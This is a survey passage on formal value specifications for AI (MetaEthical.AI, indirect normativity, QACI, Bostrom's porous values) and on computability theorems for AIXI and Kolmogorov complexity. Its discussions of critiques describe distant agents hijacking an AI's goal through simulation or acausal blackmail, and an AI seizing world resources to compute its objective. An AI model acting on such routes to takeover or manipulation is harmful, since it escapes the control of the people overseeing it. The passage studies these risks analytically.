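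Oesterheld does not intend the definition as a decision procedure for people, so he leaves aside theories like R. M. Hare's, which separates everyday moral rules from ideal moral thinking. But he notes that incomputability also makes the theory hard to judge, because nobody can calculate whether trivial agents with trivial preferences dominate the total.

Some of this can still be checked by hand. A chooser with no preferences, picking at random, would produce a block of 1,000 dead cells with probability 2^-1000, while one that wanted exactly those cells to be dead at that moment would produce it with certainty. If that goal takes 60 bits to describe, its product of prior and likelihood is 2^-60. The product for the constant function, which represents having no preferences and takes 2 bits, is 2^-1002. The formula therefore assigns the block, with near certainty, a preference for being empty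 or some similar goal. A mostly dead grid contains endless blocks of this kind. On these assumptions, large uniform structures are the trivial agents that worried Oesterheld, and he would need a different likelihood or prior to keep them from outweighing all other agents.

A person's preferences can also come true without her knowledge, which seems not to affect how she feels. The successor to this work, *Towards a Formalization of Hedonic Well-Being in Physicalist World Models* (2018), starts from attitudinal hedonism, the view that well-being depends on how far someone believes her preferences are fulfilled. According to the paper, this account probably does not fully capture well-being. The account also makes the inference harder, because one must now infer beliefs as well as goals from a physical structure.

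### Values attributed to brains

June Ku's MetaEthical.AI reads values only from adult human brains. In *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, Ku describes it as a fully technical ethical goal function for an AI. She wrote it as a program for a computer that has unlimited computing power and already has a complete causal model of the world and the brains in it.

The program first attributes to each brain a decision algorithm that describes its activity in terms of beliefs, preferences and decisions. A candidate algorithm has to match the brain's causal structure. Letting the brain run and then translating the result into the algorithm's terms must give the same decision as translating the brain's state first and then running the algorithm. Many algorithms could pass this test, and *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* sets out how Ku chooses among them. The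 best candidate compresses the brain's behaviour well, has coherent probabilities, makes decisions that serve its preferences, and explains as much as possible. The requirements that probabilities be coherent and decisions serve preferences reflect what philosophers call charity, interpreting people as reasonable where the facts allow. Compression alone is not enough, because simplicity provably cannot separate what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it.

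Next, Ku assigns meanings to the algorithm's symbols. Sense data refer to their own occurrence, and all other concepts are logical and causal combinations of sense data. A concept of fire, for example, might refer to whatever causes a certain pattern of light and heat.

People also have preferences about what to value and how to decide. A smoker can want a cigarette and also want to be rid of the craving. Ku uses these higher-order preferences to work out what a person's values would become if she decided better by her own standards. The program simulates every possible continuation of her brain and combines their utility functions, giving more weight to continuations that decide well by those standards, remain recognisably the same person, and are likely to happen. To combine the values of different people, the program replaces each person's private concepts with the events in the world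 they refer to, then computes something like a centre of gravity of the resulting values.

Ku wants to exclude "unrelated distortions of value" from this process. A commenter asked how she could recognise one, since one person's bias may be another's taste, and much of what makes people distinctive might count as distortion. Ku replied that a distortion is any change in a person's values that doesn't come from satisfying their own higher-order criteria. She expects noise, biases and mere associations to count, but the program contains no list of them. Under this definition, what counts as a distortion depends on the criteria each person happens to have, and Ku mostly does not believe in norms that bind all agents.

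Another commenter noticed that the program ranked outcomes without measuring how much better one was than another. A ranking cannot determine whether a middling outcome is better than an even chance of the best or the worst. Ku agreed and said she would probably have to rank lotteries over outcomes instead.

One reader expected the code to contain steps that nobody knows how to compute, such as mapping each brain to the values of its rational self. Ku replied that Kolmogorov complexity was the only uncomputable part she knew of, and that a finite approximation could replace it. She said the rest should be computable, although its complexity might be "super-duper exponentially exponential". At that point about 42% of the procedures had an automated test, mostly the easier ones, because code for an infinitely powerful computer is hard to test on a real one. Her project therefore has the problem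 Oesterheld described, that it is difficult to find errors in something nobody can run.

The finite approximation could also change which values the program finds. A search with a time limit can only overestimate a Kolmogorov complexity, and it may overestimate some more than others. Suppose one account of a brain has a true complexity of 900 bits and a rival has 1,000, but the search's best estimates are 1,100 and 1,010. The program then selects the rival, which may attribute different preferences to the same person. More computing time would eventually correct the error, but no one could tell when it had.

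### A person with an unlimited computer

MetaEthical.AI extrapolates only a person's reasoning. Other proposals extrapolate the whole person and define the good as whatever she would settle on after thinking for long enough. Paul Christiano (2012) made this idea precise in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. Indirect normativity is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying values through a process that finds them.

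Let H be a mathematical model of a human brain, and let T be an ideal computer with unlimited memory and speed. H can use T to run any program, build a pleasant place to live, create colleagues and think for as long as she likes. The process eventually returns a number, U, which the AI aims to maximise. The AI can influence U because the people inside the process can use T to simulate the AI and return a higher number if it behaves well. They might, for example, reward it for replacing itself with a different sort of agent. The AI doesn't have to run the process if it can form reasonable beliefs about the result.

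Christiano called this the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, though he did not consider it an adequate solution. In *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, the post that announced it, he wrote that nobody would want to run an AI with these values, but that a precise definition lets people state precise objections.

A commenter on *Extrapolating values without outsourcing* explains that a person can produce a long string of bits, and H is then the program most likely, under the universal prior, to have generated that string. H should behave like an upload, a simulation of the person detailed enough to think as she does. Brain scan data could be used in place of the string she produces.

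However, the most likely program may not be a model of the person. In *Hazards for formal specifications*, Christiano (2011) warned that if the universe has a short description, the best description of someone's behaviour will consist mostly of that description. Suppose that a good model of her brain takes a trillion bits, while the laws of physics and her position in the universe take 2,000. The prior overwhelmingly favours the shorter program, which reproduces her string by computing the universe and copying out the right part. That program contains no separate model of her that anyone could connect to T. Christiano also worried that an agent with far greater resources could simulate the person and her surroundings, and so control what the experiment records without her noticing.

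The AI may also need a universal prior to connect the H in its goal with the people it observes. One participant in the discussion called this the sketchy part. Another suggested the AI could ask the simulated human which prior to use, but the AI would already need a prior to work out her answer.

The computer T creates another problem, because the process never returns a number if H starts a program that never ends. Christiano could stop every program after a million years, but he wants H to be able to run arbitrarily long calculations, and no general test can identify the programs that never end. A commenter proposed keeping the time limit and giving T a halting oracle. If H always finishes after finitely many questions to the oracle, U remains limit computable. An ordinary computer can assume that every program H asks about runs forever, correct the assumption whenever one halts, and redo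 the rest of the process each time.

Many critics doubted that a person could do the job. One imagined someone who becomes resentful after ten years in a box and gives the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that she could start by making her surroundings extremely pleasant and creating a community to work with. The critic answered that total control over her surroundings would give her a tremendous incentive to put off the work forever. Another critic thought it far too hard for one person to build a stable society of simulated people while keeping her own values from drifting.

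Christiano himself also noted that H would soon realise she was in a hypothetical situation, and might change her mind about how much hypothetical people matter. A commenter pointed out that if human values are partly selfish, H and her companions would eventually make the AI serve them rather than the biological people who built it. Someone else noted that a decent person would refuse to search for our world by simulating every possible Earth, because some would be full of suffering.

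*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* argues that the choices behind the model are moral choices, even if they don't look like it. Hunger makes people less charitable, which is a reason to leave it out of the model, but the capacity to go hungry is also part of what makes people care about suffering. Someone also has to choose the person to simulate, the time of her life at which the simulation starts, her environment and how long she has to think. The post suggests that each choice could have a powerful effect on the outcome, although her moral views might settle down in the long run. Nobody can run the process to see which is true. If the choices do matter, whoever makes them is choosing values with very little idea of what those values will be.

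*Extrapolating values without outsourcing* rejects the whole approach as having no practical value. The post recommends explaining scientifically how people make decisions, identifying the essentials of that process, and improving it by its own standards, much as Ku tries to do. The commenter who had explained the bit string replied that he knew of no workable way to begin the direct task, while the indirect one at least seemed possible to work on.

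Even a sound definition might be useless to the AI. A commenter on Christiano's announcement imagined replacing the brain data with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The definition of H would then begin with an exhaustive search for data with that fingerprint. U would be the same number as before, and we would still be confident that it counts torture as bad, but an AI that could not break the hash could not discover this from the formula. Christiano's essay had suggested that the AI could borrow people's own models of other people, or ask them. The commenter answered that the AI would first need a usable model of a human, and that nobody knows how to put a question about torture in formal terms. The example shows that two definitions of the same number can differ completely in how much they guide an agent. The agent's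 existing knowledge of people matters as much as the formula, as does its ability to tell that the formula refers to a person.

The AI might also consume the world's resources to work out its goal, U, and learn only afterwards that the people inside H's computer wanted the world intact. One participant thought that an AI able to see why it should take over the world could also see why it should avoid destroying it. He was more worried that, with a realistic amount of computing power, the AI would never do anything.

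Another interpretation from the same discussion is that the proposal is an acausal trade, an exchange between parties who cannot communicate and who act on predictions of each other. The people in H's world care about our world, which the AI controls, and they control the number that H's world returns, which is the only thing the AI cares about.

Agents that can trade in this way may also be able to threaten each other. *An argument against indirect normativity*, a 2013 post, reports an objection that Christiano agreed was serious. The post omits the details because the forum had banned the topic, but the comments mostly discuss blackmail by distant or hypothetical agents. One commenter accepted that a distant agent could take over an AI this way, but argued that the danger doesn't depend on the AI having an indirect goal. Another suggested that the simulated researchers could notice any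 problem that we can, and could refuse to bargain until they understood it. The AI's own bargaining would then be the weak point, since the AI might lose control before it had worked out what the researchers wanted.

### Answers to questions that nobody sent

Tamsin Leake's QACI, short for question-answer counterfactual intervals, leaves the person in her own world. A computer sends her a file as the question, and she thinks about it for perhaps a day before sending a file back. The AI's goal depends on what she would have answered if the question file had instead contained, say, a request for a good way to score the AI's possible actions.

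The definition has to pick out these files from all possible computable universes. Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal*, use simplicity weights based on a universal prior at every stage of the search. Simpler initial states of a universe get more weight. Within each universe, a pair of programs locates the question file. One program splits a state of the world into the file and everything else, and the other recombines them, optionally with a different file of the same length. Short, fast programs get more weight, and so do altered worlds that share most of their past with the original. Running physics forward from the altered world should then lead to the answer.

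Two more files, one from before the question and one from after it, help to identify the right universe. They could contain the AI's code, an explanation of the plan and a large part of the internet. Leake and Persson also try not to penalise our world for being old, by making the weight of time step n fall roughly as 1/n². The millionth step then gets about a trillionth of the first step's weight. If the weight halved at every step, the millionth would get about 10^-301,030 of the first step's weight.

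The person writes her answer as formal mathematics. If she needs more than a day, she can write a formula that passes her notes on as the next question, and repeat this for as many intervals as she likes. The final answer is a function that scores actions. The AI is supposed to choose the action with the best score, averaged over every universe and location in the search, but it cannot compute that average, so it has to guess. By Tarski's theorem, no sufficiently rich language can define truth for all its own sentences, so she has to write her answers in a weaker language than the one that defines QACI.

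Someone in another universe could imitate the files to control the answer. Suppose it takes 500 bits to specify our world and the file's place in it, and 490 bits to specify a powerful civilisation and the place where it keeps a copy. The copy then gets 1,024 times as much weight as the original. Leake and Persson try to prevent this by having the programs select the matching states that are closest in time. They also attach a signature to each answer. The AI must be unable to compute the signature, and computing it must take more time than the locating programs have. Otherwise a short program could invent an answer instead of finding one. They have requirements for the signature function but no finished design, and suggest that it might need a quantum computer.

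*a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* concedes that in other worlds the locating program would return garbage nearly all the time. The hope is that the correct cases will be consistent enough to stand out from the noise. In the later mathematics, Leake and Persson rescale the answers from each question location to add up to 1, so that a correct location doesn't lose influence if its answer is hard to find. But the rescaling also helps incorrect locations, which works against this hope. If only a millionth of the weight at some wrong location leads to a usable answer, that answer gets the location's full influence. The proposal therefore relies heavily on the signatures, and nobody has shown that they would be enough.

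### Following the machines of other civilisations

The proposals by Ku, Christiano and Leake all need a formula that refers to actual human beings. Nick Bostrom's *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (2014) considers what programmers could do if they cannot define human values in time. They might get an AI to follow the lead of other superintelligent AIs elsewhere in reality, hoping that some of those have values close to ours.

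An early version would have the AI copy whatever alien AIs build. An imperfect copy would have to be similar in the ways that matter to us, but by crude physical measures a large person may be closer to a cylinder of the same size and mass than to a small person. Another version would have the AI work out what program an alien AI would send if a message on a screen asked for one. The aliens could then use their superior ability to encode values, but the programmers would need to define the hypothetical question and find a way to detect superintelligent agents inside the AI's model of the world.

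Bostrom's new idea is to give the AI something to trade. The programmers make it want a "cookie", such as a particular one-megabyte data file, to exist in as many distant places as possible. He calls this a porous value because the cookies would be spread over a huge volume but fill almost none of it. Our AI can't make cookies in distant regions, but the AIs there can, using very few of their resources. In return, by acausal trade, they get some influence over what our AI does, and those with some sympathy for the species that build AIs might use that influence to help us.

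The porous value can accompany another goal. If U₁ is the main utility function and U₂, between 0 and 1, measures how far the porous value is satisfied, then for U₁ ≥ 0 Bostrom suggests

$$U = U_1(1+\gamma U_2)+\varepsilon U_2$$

where γ sets the importance of cookies and ε is a tiny number that keeps the AI interested in them even when U₁ is zero. Suppose the programmers fail and U₁ turns out to be the number of paperclips. The AI controls 10^11 galaxies, γ is 0.1, and U₂ is the fraction of alien AIs that make a cookie. Raising U₂ from 0 to 0.01 multiplies U by 1.001, so the AI should be willing to give up about a thousandth of its galaxies, or 10^8. Bostrom's own figure of 10^9 is ten times what his formula gives. He then assumes that the aliens capture 1% of this surplus, that 1% of them have any human-friendly values, and that such values have 1% of the say among those. That leaves about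 100 galaxies for humanity, or a thousand by Bostrom's count.

A cookie has to be easy for human programmers to define and easy for a superintelligence to guess, but hard for another civilisation at our level to discover. A superintelligence can make many guesses, since it could produce a septillion different files with little effort. Bostrom explains why the human genome would be a bad choice, although it seems likely to attract AIs whose makers resembled us. In a small universe, nobody else has our genome, so nobody can guess the recipe. In a universe large enough for other species to share it, there are so many civilisations that almost any genome is the recipe for some AI's cookie. An alien AI could then make nearly any genome and expect to find a trading partner, so choosing ours would not match us with AIs of similar origin.

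The measure U₂ is just as hard to define well. If it is the fraction of all regions of space that contain a cookie, and superintelligences exist in only one region in 10^200, then trade can hardly change U₂ and our AI will ignore it. If it is the fraction of superintelligences that make a cookie, an alien AI has a reason to spawn copies of itself so that it counts more than once. Bostrom suggests counting only AIs that arose independently, but an alien AI might then try to prevent others from arising. If too many AIs want a share of the influence, making all those cookies uses up the gains from trade, so he would count only the nearest N. And if other civilisations' AIs want similar cookies, ours could wait for another AI to trade for them. He would therefore count a cookie only if its maker made it in order to trade with our AI. That condition requires defining another counterfactual, and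 each such repair makes this alternative to defining human values less simple.

Bostrom's paper uses the Solomonoff prior as an analogy. His formula contains no universal prior, although the AI needs some prior over the rest of reality to estimate which agents exist there. Designers worried about choosing the wrong prior can mix several, including Solomonoff priors for different programming languages and one that allows for uncomputable universes. Data can never raise the weight of a hypothesis that starts at zero, but mixing ten priors in equal shares lowers a hypothesis's weight by at most a factor of ten compared with its weight in any one of them. This is equivalent to adding 3.3 bits to the hypothesis's description, and a superintelligence with plenty of data would soon make up the difference.

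Bostrom proposes to treat values the same way, an approach he calls utility diversification. It may be more important for an AI to give human values some weight than to give them all the weight. This works best for values that a limited amount of resources can satisfy. Suppose an AI with 10^11 galaxies maximises 0.1H + 0.9P, where P is the fraction of galaxies it turns into paperclips and H measures human values on a scale from 0 to 1. If 1,000 galaxies are enough to maximise H, using them for people adds 0.1 to the total and lowers the paperclip term by only 0.000000009. But if H is also proportional to the number of galaxies, as it would be for a utilitarian who wants as many happy minds as possible, each galaxy adds nine times as much to the total when turned into paperclips, so the AI leaves none for people.

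Bostrom sees a weaker case for mixing even such insatiable values, because one object can sometimes serve two of them. If we want as many duck-like things as possible but don't know whether "duck-like" means walking or quacking like a duck, we can reward both, and the AI may find an efficient way to build things that do both. He would still exclude any component that might be evil or hostile to people. As long as every component is at worst neutral, he thinks the mixture risks at most some dilution of the value of our resources.

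## Theorems on approximating an incomputable ideal

An AI with a goal like Christiano's or Leake's would have to estimate a number it cannot compute, and act while the estimate is still changing. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter worked out when such estimates converge for AIXI, the ideal agent that weights every environment by its simplicity. Their results depend on seemingly minor details of AIXI's definition, such as what happens to the rewards in a world that ends.

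*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* requires an ideal agent to be limit computable because theoretical answers are "useless if they cannot be approximated in practice". Whether a program halts on a given input is limit computable, but whether it halts on every input is not. A computer can test more and more inputs, but there are always others left, and no computable rule for guessing settles on the right answer for every program. The arithmetical hierarchy sorts such questions by how "there is" and "for every" alternate in them. "There is a step at which the program halts" is on the first level, and "for every input there is a step at which the program halts" is on the second. A computer needs a halting oracle even to approach the answer to the second question.

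### The prior and its variants

The probabilities that the Solomonoff prior M gives for the next symbol are limit computable. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017) shows why no program can compute them. If one could, another program could use it to print a 0 wherever M gives 1 a probability above one half, and a 1 everywhere else. M gives each of these bits a probability of at most one half, so it gives the first t bits together at most 2^-t. But M also gives any beginning of a program's output a probability of at least 2^-n, where n is the program's length in bits. If the program that prints this sequence is 100 bits long, M would have to give the first 101 bits a probability of at least 2^-100 and at most 2^-101, which is a contradiction.

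Leaving out programs that print part of a sequence and then nothing more makes the prior much harder to approximate. To show this, Leike and Hutter design a universal machine with programs that print a distinctive beginning and then run a series of checks, printing another 0 whenever a check succeeds. Such a program prints forever only if every check succeeds. The checks could be whether some other program halts on input 1, input 2 and so on, so anyone who could approximate the weight of the endless sequences alone could settle in the limit whether that other program halts on every input. No ordinary computer can do this, even in the limit. Solomonoff's own fix, which passes the missing weight to the programs that do continue, keeps the prior limit computable.

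A specification like Kosoy's, which adds up utility over infinite universes, has the same difficulty if it counts only programs that print forever. Let U be 1 for universes that begin with a certain string and 0 for all others. E[U] is then the total weight of the complete universes that begin with that string. Although U is very easy to compute, no single program can approximate E[U] for every string on Leike and Hutter's machine.

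### Worlds that end, and ties

Hutter's original definition of AIXI with an infinite horizon has the same weakness. It uses what Leike and Hutter call the iterative value, which adds up rewards over all histories of length m and then lets m grow:

$$W=\lim_{m\to\infty}\sum_{e_{1:m}}\nu(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})\,(\gamma_1r_1+\cdots+\gamma_mr_m)$$

Here ν is the environment, r_k is the reward at step k and γ_k is its discount. A history that ends before step m drops out of the sum, along with any rewards it contained. The recursive value counts each reward as it arrives:

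$$V=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\sum_{e_{1:k}}\gamma_k\,r_k\,\nu(e_{1:k}\,\|\,a_{1:k})$$

Leike and Hutter compare recursive and iterative value in a world with two actions. One gives a reward of 1 and ends the world. The other gives a small reward, say 0.01, and the world goes on forever without further rewards. Ignoring discounting, the recursive values are 1 and 0.01, but the iterative values are 0 and 0.01. An agent that maximises iterative value chooses the second action, because it counts only the timelines in which it survives forever.

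To estimate iterative value, an agent has to know which environments never stop producing percepts, which is another "for every step there is" question. As the horizon m increases, the sum rises with new rewards and falls as histories drop out. With recursive value, a longer horizon can only add to the sum if no reward is negative, so the value is limit computable.

Ties are the other obstacle. Suppose an agent has two levers. The right one always gives a reward of 1, while the left one gives 1 in world i only if a certain program halts on input i. The worlds have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The levers have equal expected reward if and only if the program halts on every input, which is not limit computable, so neither is the choice of an agent that must pull the left lever in a tie and the right one otherwise. Leike and Hutter use an environment of this kind to prove that exact optimality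 can fail to be limit computable even with recursive value. But the wrong choice may lose very little reward. Once the program has halted on the first ten inputs, the left lever's expected reward is at least 1,023/1,024, so an agent that tolerates a loss of a thousandth can pull either.

An ε-optimal agent may fall short of the best achievable value, but never by more than ε. Leike and Hutter's version compares values rounded to multiples of ε/2, so tiny differences cannot keep changing its choice. With recursive value, this agent is limit computable. The tolerance ε can also shrink over time at any computable rate, so Leike and Hutter don't consider it much of a restriction.

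| Agent | Exactly optimal | ε-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI with iterative value | Not limit computable on some universal machines | Not limit computable on some universal machines |
| AIXI with recursive value | Incomputable; limit computable with a halting oracle | Limit computable, but incomputable on some universal machines |
| An agent that knows its environment, which is computable and never ends | Limit computable | Computable |

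### A choice that depends on whether a program halts

Suppose action A is worth 0.5, while action B is worth 0.6 if a program p halts and 0.4 if it never does. With ε = 0.1, the agent can choose either action without looking at p, because the worse action is only 0.1 below the better one. (Leike and Hutter require the loss to be strictly less than ε, so on their definition ε would have to be slightly above 0.1.) With ε = 0.05, the agent must take B if p halts and A if it doesn't, so a program that chose acceptably for every p would solve the halting problem.

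The agent can still plan on A and switch to B if p halts. For every p, this plan eventually contains the right action.

Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI can face choices of this sort. They design a universal machine that gives a weight of 1/2 to one hypothesis and a combined weight of 1/8 to all the others. Under the first hypothesis, after a signal that encodes a number n, a safe action gives a reward of 1/2 at every step forever, while a risky action gives 1 at every step if the nth program halts and ends the world if it doesn't. If the program halts, this hypothesis favours the risky action by 1/2 × (1 − 1/2), or 1/4. The other hypotheses can reduce that lead by at most 1/8, so the risky action stays ahead by at least 1/8. If the program never halts, the safe action leads by at least 1/8 for the same reason. Any agent that stays within 1/9 of the best possible value must therefore choose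 correctly every time, and its choices would reveal which programs halt. Leike and Hutter leave open whether this is true of every universal machine.

They do prove that exact AIXI is incomputable on all of them. Imagine an environment that gives reward 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and reward 1 at every step after the agent first does something else. If AIXI were computable, this environment would be computable too, and AIXI would give it some weight, say 0.001. There, AIXI would learn to expect rewards close to 0, until the expected value of continuing fell below 0.001. Deviating would have an expected value of at least 0.001, so AIXI would have to deviate from what AIXI does, which is a contradiction.

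An agent that has to consider every program that might be its world cannot compute ε-optimal actions, but planning is not the cause. If the agent already knows its environment, and that environment is computable and never ends, it can compute such actions by searching far enough ahead. For example, if the discount halves at every step and ε is 0.01, the agent can ignore everything beyond the next eight steps, because later steps carry only 1/256 of the total discount weight.

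How reassuring ε-optimality is depends on what the reward scale covers. Losing a tenth of the reward in a board game matters little, but if a scale from 0 to 1 covers the entire future of humanity, an agent with ε = 0.1 may forgo a tenth of that future's value.

### Utility functions over whole histories

Wyeth and Hutter's version of AIXI, which scores whole histories instead of adding up rewards, has an optimal policy whenever its utility function is continuous.

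A utility function u is continuous if, for every infinite history ω,

$$u(\omega)=\lim_{n\to\infty}\ \inf_{\omega'\sqsupseteq\,\omega_{1:n}}u(\omega')=\lim_{n\to\infty}\ \sup_{\omega'\sqsupseteq\,\omega_{1:n}}u(\omega')$$

The infimum and supremum are the worst and best utilities among all histories that share the first n steps of ω. Continuity means that the gap between them shrinks to zero as n grows, so later steps eventually make little difference to the utility. The utility function of Kosoy's glider maximiser is continuous in the grid's history. With β = 1/2, all the steps after step 20 together add less than 0.002 to the total.

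Wyeth and Hutter give an example of what goes wrong otherwise. An agent can claim a reward only once, and gets 1 − 1/t for claiming it at step t. Claiming at step 10 is worth 0.9, claiming at step 100 is worth 0.99, and never claiming is worth 0. Claiming one step later is always better, so there is no optimal policy. The function is discontinuous at the history in which the agent never claims, because that history is worth 0 but one that agrees with it for a million steps can be worth almost 1. If the reward also lost 10% of its value at every step, the best time to claim would be step 4, for a reward of about 0.49.

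Continuity guarantees that an optimal policy exists. There is always a sequence of policies whose values approach the supremum. Because there are finitely many actions and percepts, infinitely many of these policies must agree on the first step, infinitely many of those must also agree on the second, and so on. The policy that follows the agreed behaviour at every step therefore matches nearly optimal policies for arbitrarily many steps. Continuity makes later differences negligible, so this policy's value equals the supremum. In the claiming example, which lacks continuity, the policies "claim at step 100", "claim at step 1,000" and so on have values that approach the supremum, but the behaviour they agree on is never to claim, which is worth nothing.

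Because each step has only finitely many possible outcomes, a continuous function on infinite histories is also bounded. Requiring continuity therefore rules out the unbounded functions that de Blanc showed to have undefined expected utility. A bounded function can still be discontinuous, as in the claiming example, where the reward never exceeds 1.

### The procrastination paradox

Discontinuous goals also cause trouble for agents that rely on their successors. One example is an endless line of agents who all want somebody to press a button and don't care when. The first agent doesn't press it because it expects a later one to. Every later agent reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button. *Embedded Agency* (2019) attributes this to agents trusting their future selves without a reason to.

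*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, a post on the Alignment Forum, makes the reasoning precise. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that gives probabilities for what programs will output, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. Let B_i be the claim that agent i or some later agent presses the button. Agent i must press if the oracle gives B_{i+1} a probability below 1, and may do anything otherwise. Suppose B_i had a probability below 1. Then B_{i+1} would too, because B_i is true whenever B_{i+1} is. Agent i would therefore press, making B_i certain, which is a contradiction. So the oracle must give every B_i a probability of 1, and no agent has to press. These probabilities are consistent with one another even if no agent ever presses, in which case every B_i is false.

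One commenter pointed out that the chain of promises never ends. In a finite universe, or with a deadline the agents set in advance, some agent presses the button. Another commenter found it hard to take the paradox seriously, since agents seem unlikely to defer to their successors forever in practice. The post mentions a proposal to require a continuous utility function. If pressing the button loses 10% of its value at every step, then leaving it to a successor is worth at most 90% of pressing it now, so the first agent presses it however much it trusts the others.

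People may hold goals that violate continuity, though, and a theory that requires it cannot represent them. In the discussion of the post, one participant asked whether a wonderful civilisation that eventually dies could ever last long enough to be almost as good as one that lasts forever. If the utility function is continuous, some finite length of time must be enough. The function that Kosoy proposed for human lifespans, which gives every finite life less than 1 and an endless life 2, is discontinuous. The agent can never rule out that a long life will end, so the jump from 1 to 2 always depends on the infinitely distant future.

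### Counting missing probability at its worst

Wyeth and Hutter also studied how closely a computer can approximate the value of a policy when some environments may stop producing percepts. To value the probability that then goes missing, they use the Choquet integral, which comes from the theory of imprecise probability. For a utility function u that is never negative, it is

$$\oint u\,d\nu=\int_0^\infty \nu(u\ge b)\,db$$

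This equals the lowest expected utility that any distribution of the missing probability among the possible continuations could give. When a prediction breaks off, the agent assumes that the worst possible continuation follows.

In the earlier environment, action 2 gives twice the reward of action 1 but may end the interaction. Action 1 had a value of 1, and always choosing action 2 had a value of either 2/3 or 2, depending on how the agent treated the missing probability. The Choquet integral gives always choosing action 2 a value of 4/3, because the lowest reward in this environment is 1 and the agent assumes it would get at least that after the interaction ends. If rewards of 0 were also possible, the integral would give 2/3, the same as the recursive value. The agent's choice between the two actions therefore depends on which rewards it considers possible, even if it never receives them.

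Under these rules, Wyeth and Hutter prove that if the utility function is continuous and lower semicomputable, and the probabilities are lower semicomputable, then the value of a policy is lower semicomputable too. A program can run through histories of increasing length and multiply a lower bound on each one's probability by a lower bound on the utility of its worst continuation. Both bounds only rise, so the estimate does too. The value of the best policy is also lower semicomputable, because a program can estimate all the policies in parallel and keep the highest estimate so far.

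The theorem covers some utility functions that no program can compute. Suppose an agent writes down one program at every step and gets utility 2^-n if the nth program halts. The total can't be computed in general, but running the programs gives an estimate that rises toward it as they halt, so the utility function is lower semicomputable. It is also continuous, because everything after step n adds at most 2^-n, so the theorem applies. If the agent instead got 2^-n when the nth program ran forever, the estimate would start high and fall as programs halted, and the theorem would not apply.

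Specifications of human values are more likely to resemble the second case, or a mixture of the two. The version of Christiano's proposal with a halting oracle is limit computable, but its estimates can fall whenever the imagined person learns that a program has halted. Oesterheld's inferred preferences involve ratios of probabilities, which can rise or fall. Wyeth and Hutter plan to investigate utility functions at higher levels of the arithmetical hierarchy.

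Even for functions that qualify, the theorem gives limited help with decisions. Choosing between two actions still requires the difference between their values, which is only limit computable. Conditioning on the agent's observations usually destroys lower semicomputability too. Wyeth and Hutter note that the agent can avoid this by not dividing by the probability of its observations, since dividing every option's value by the same number doesn't change which is best. They add that Leike and Hutter's ε-optimal agents require only that values be limit computable, so lower semicomputability does not directly improve that result.

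The Choquet integral's pessimism also lacks a clear justification. In *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*, an informal account of the same research, Wyeth sees no obvious philosophical reason to assume the worst about what one doesn't know. A commenter replied that an agent cannot optimise what it is ignorant of, so those outcomes will probably be worse than the ones it controls. That supports some pessimism, but not assuming the worst possible outcome. Assigning other utilities to histories that break off, however, can make the value impossible to approach from below. The chance that a history ends at a particular point is the difference between two quantities whose estimates rise as the computation proceeds, so the estimate of that chance can fall.

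A utility function over percepts may also fail to refer to the people it is supposed to be about. Wyeth observes that AIXI's model of the world may compute only what AIXI perceives, so nobody should expect to find "little humans" running around everywhere in it. *AIXI with general utility functions*, the post that introduced the updated paper, places any safety application much later and doesn't assume that a safe and useful utility function will be easy to write down.

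### Estimating Kolmogorov complexity

Several specifications weight universes, brains or utility functions by 2^-K, but programs can approximate K only from above, not from below. Searches and file compressors give upper bounds, and no general method can certify that a bound is the best possible, as *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* explains. Vitányi shows that, for any time limit, however generous, and any margin of error, a search within that limit overestimates the complexity of infinitely many strings by more than that margin.

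Compressors can still be useful on some kinds of data. Vitányi assumes that natural data contain mostly regularities that a good compressor finds, and few hidden mathematical constructions like the digits of pi. *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) similarly says that standard compressors should give reasonable estimates for data from a device with little computational power, such as a finite-state transducer, but not for data from a system capable of complicated computations. Vitányi also cites a result that, for data from a known class of models, the probability of an error of more than k bits falls exponentially with k, though nobody had yet worked out which concrete classes it applies to.

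The complexity of most objects that matter for value specifications is hard to estimate. A universe that follows short laws can look random to a compressor after a few thousand steps, and a utility function that refers to someone's idealised deliberation contains a long computation. Simple utility functions are no easier. Some researchers estimate the complexity of very short strings by counting how often small machines print them, but Vitányi objects that the theorem behind this method contains an unknown constant. He thinks the constant is much larger than 100 bits, while the complexities being estimated are below 20.

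An error in K has an exponential effect on a prior. In the earlier example of Oesterheld's method, there were three candidate utility functions for a ten-cell structure, and u₂, with a length of 4 bits, had a posterior of 89%. Suppose the search has so far found only a 14-bit program for u₂ but has the right lengths for the others. The prior weight of u₂ falls by a factor of 1,024, and its posterior drops below 1%. The posterior of the 10-bit function u₃ rises from 7% to about 66%. Since u₂ assigns higher utility to history h and u₃ to h′, the structure's welfare now appears to be higher in h′, and nothing in the calculation shows that the length of u₂ is overestimated by 10 bits.

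Proof cannot always settle which of two utility functions is simpler either. Proving that u is simpler than v requires an upper bound on K(u) and a higher lower bound on K(v). *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) presents Gregory Chaitin's theorem that a sound mathematical theory cannot prove any string to be much more complex than the theory itself. Suppose a theory cannot prove that any string's complexity exceeds 10,000 bits. If the shortest known program for u has 20,000 bits, the theory can never prove that v is more complex than u, even if v needs a program of a million bits. Several philosophers have criticised Chaitin's further idea that a theory's complexity measures its power, but ranking utility functions doesn't depend on that idea.

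Vitányi reports that a program can compute a fairly short list that is certain to contain a nearly shortest program for x. The number of entries is roughly the square of the length of x. But someone still has to find out which entries print x, and some may run forever. A specification could perhaps use such a list to narrow down the candidates, but the list would not provide the weights.

### Convergence, known error and good choices

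People who defend an approximation may be claiming that its estimates converge, that the agent knows how large its error is, or that the agent's choices are good now. The theorems establish convergence for ε-optimal AIXI with recursive value, and for Kolmogorov complexity K. Convergence gives no guarantee to an agent with a deadline, because the estimates may settle only long after the deadline has passed.

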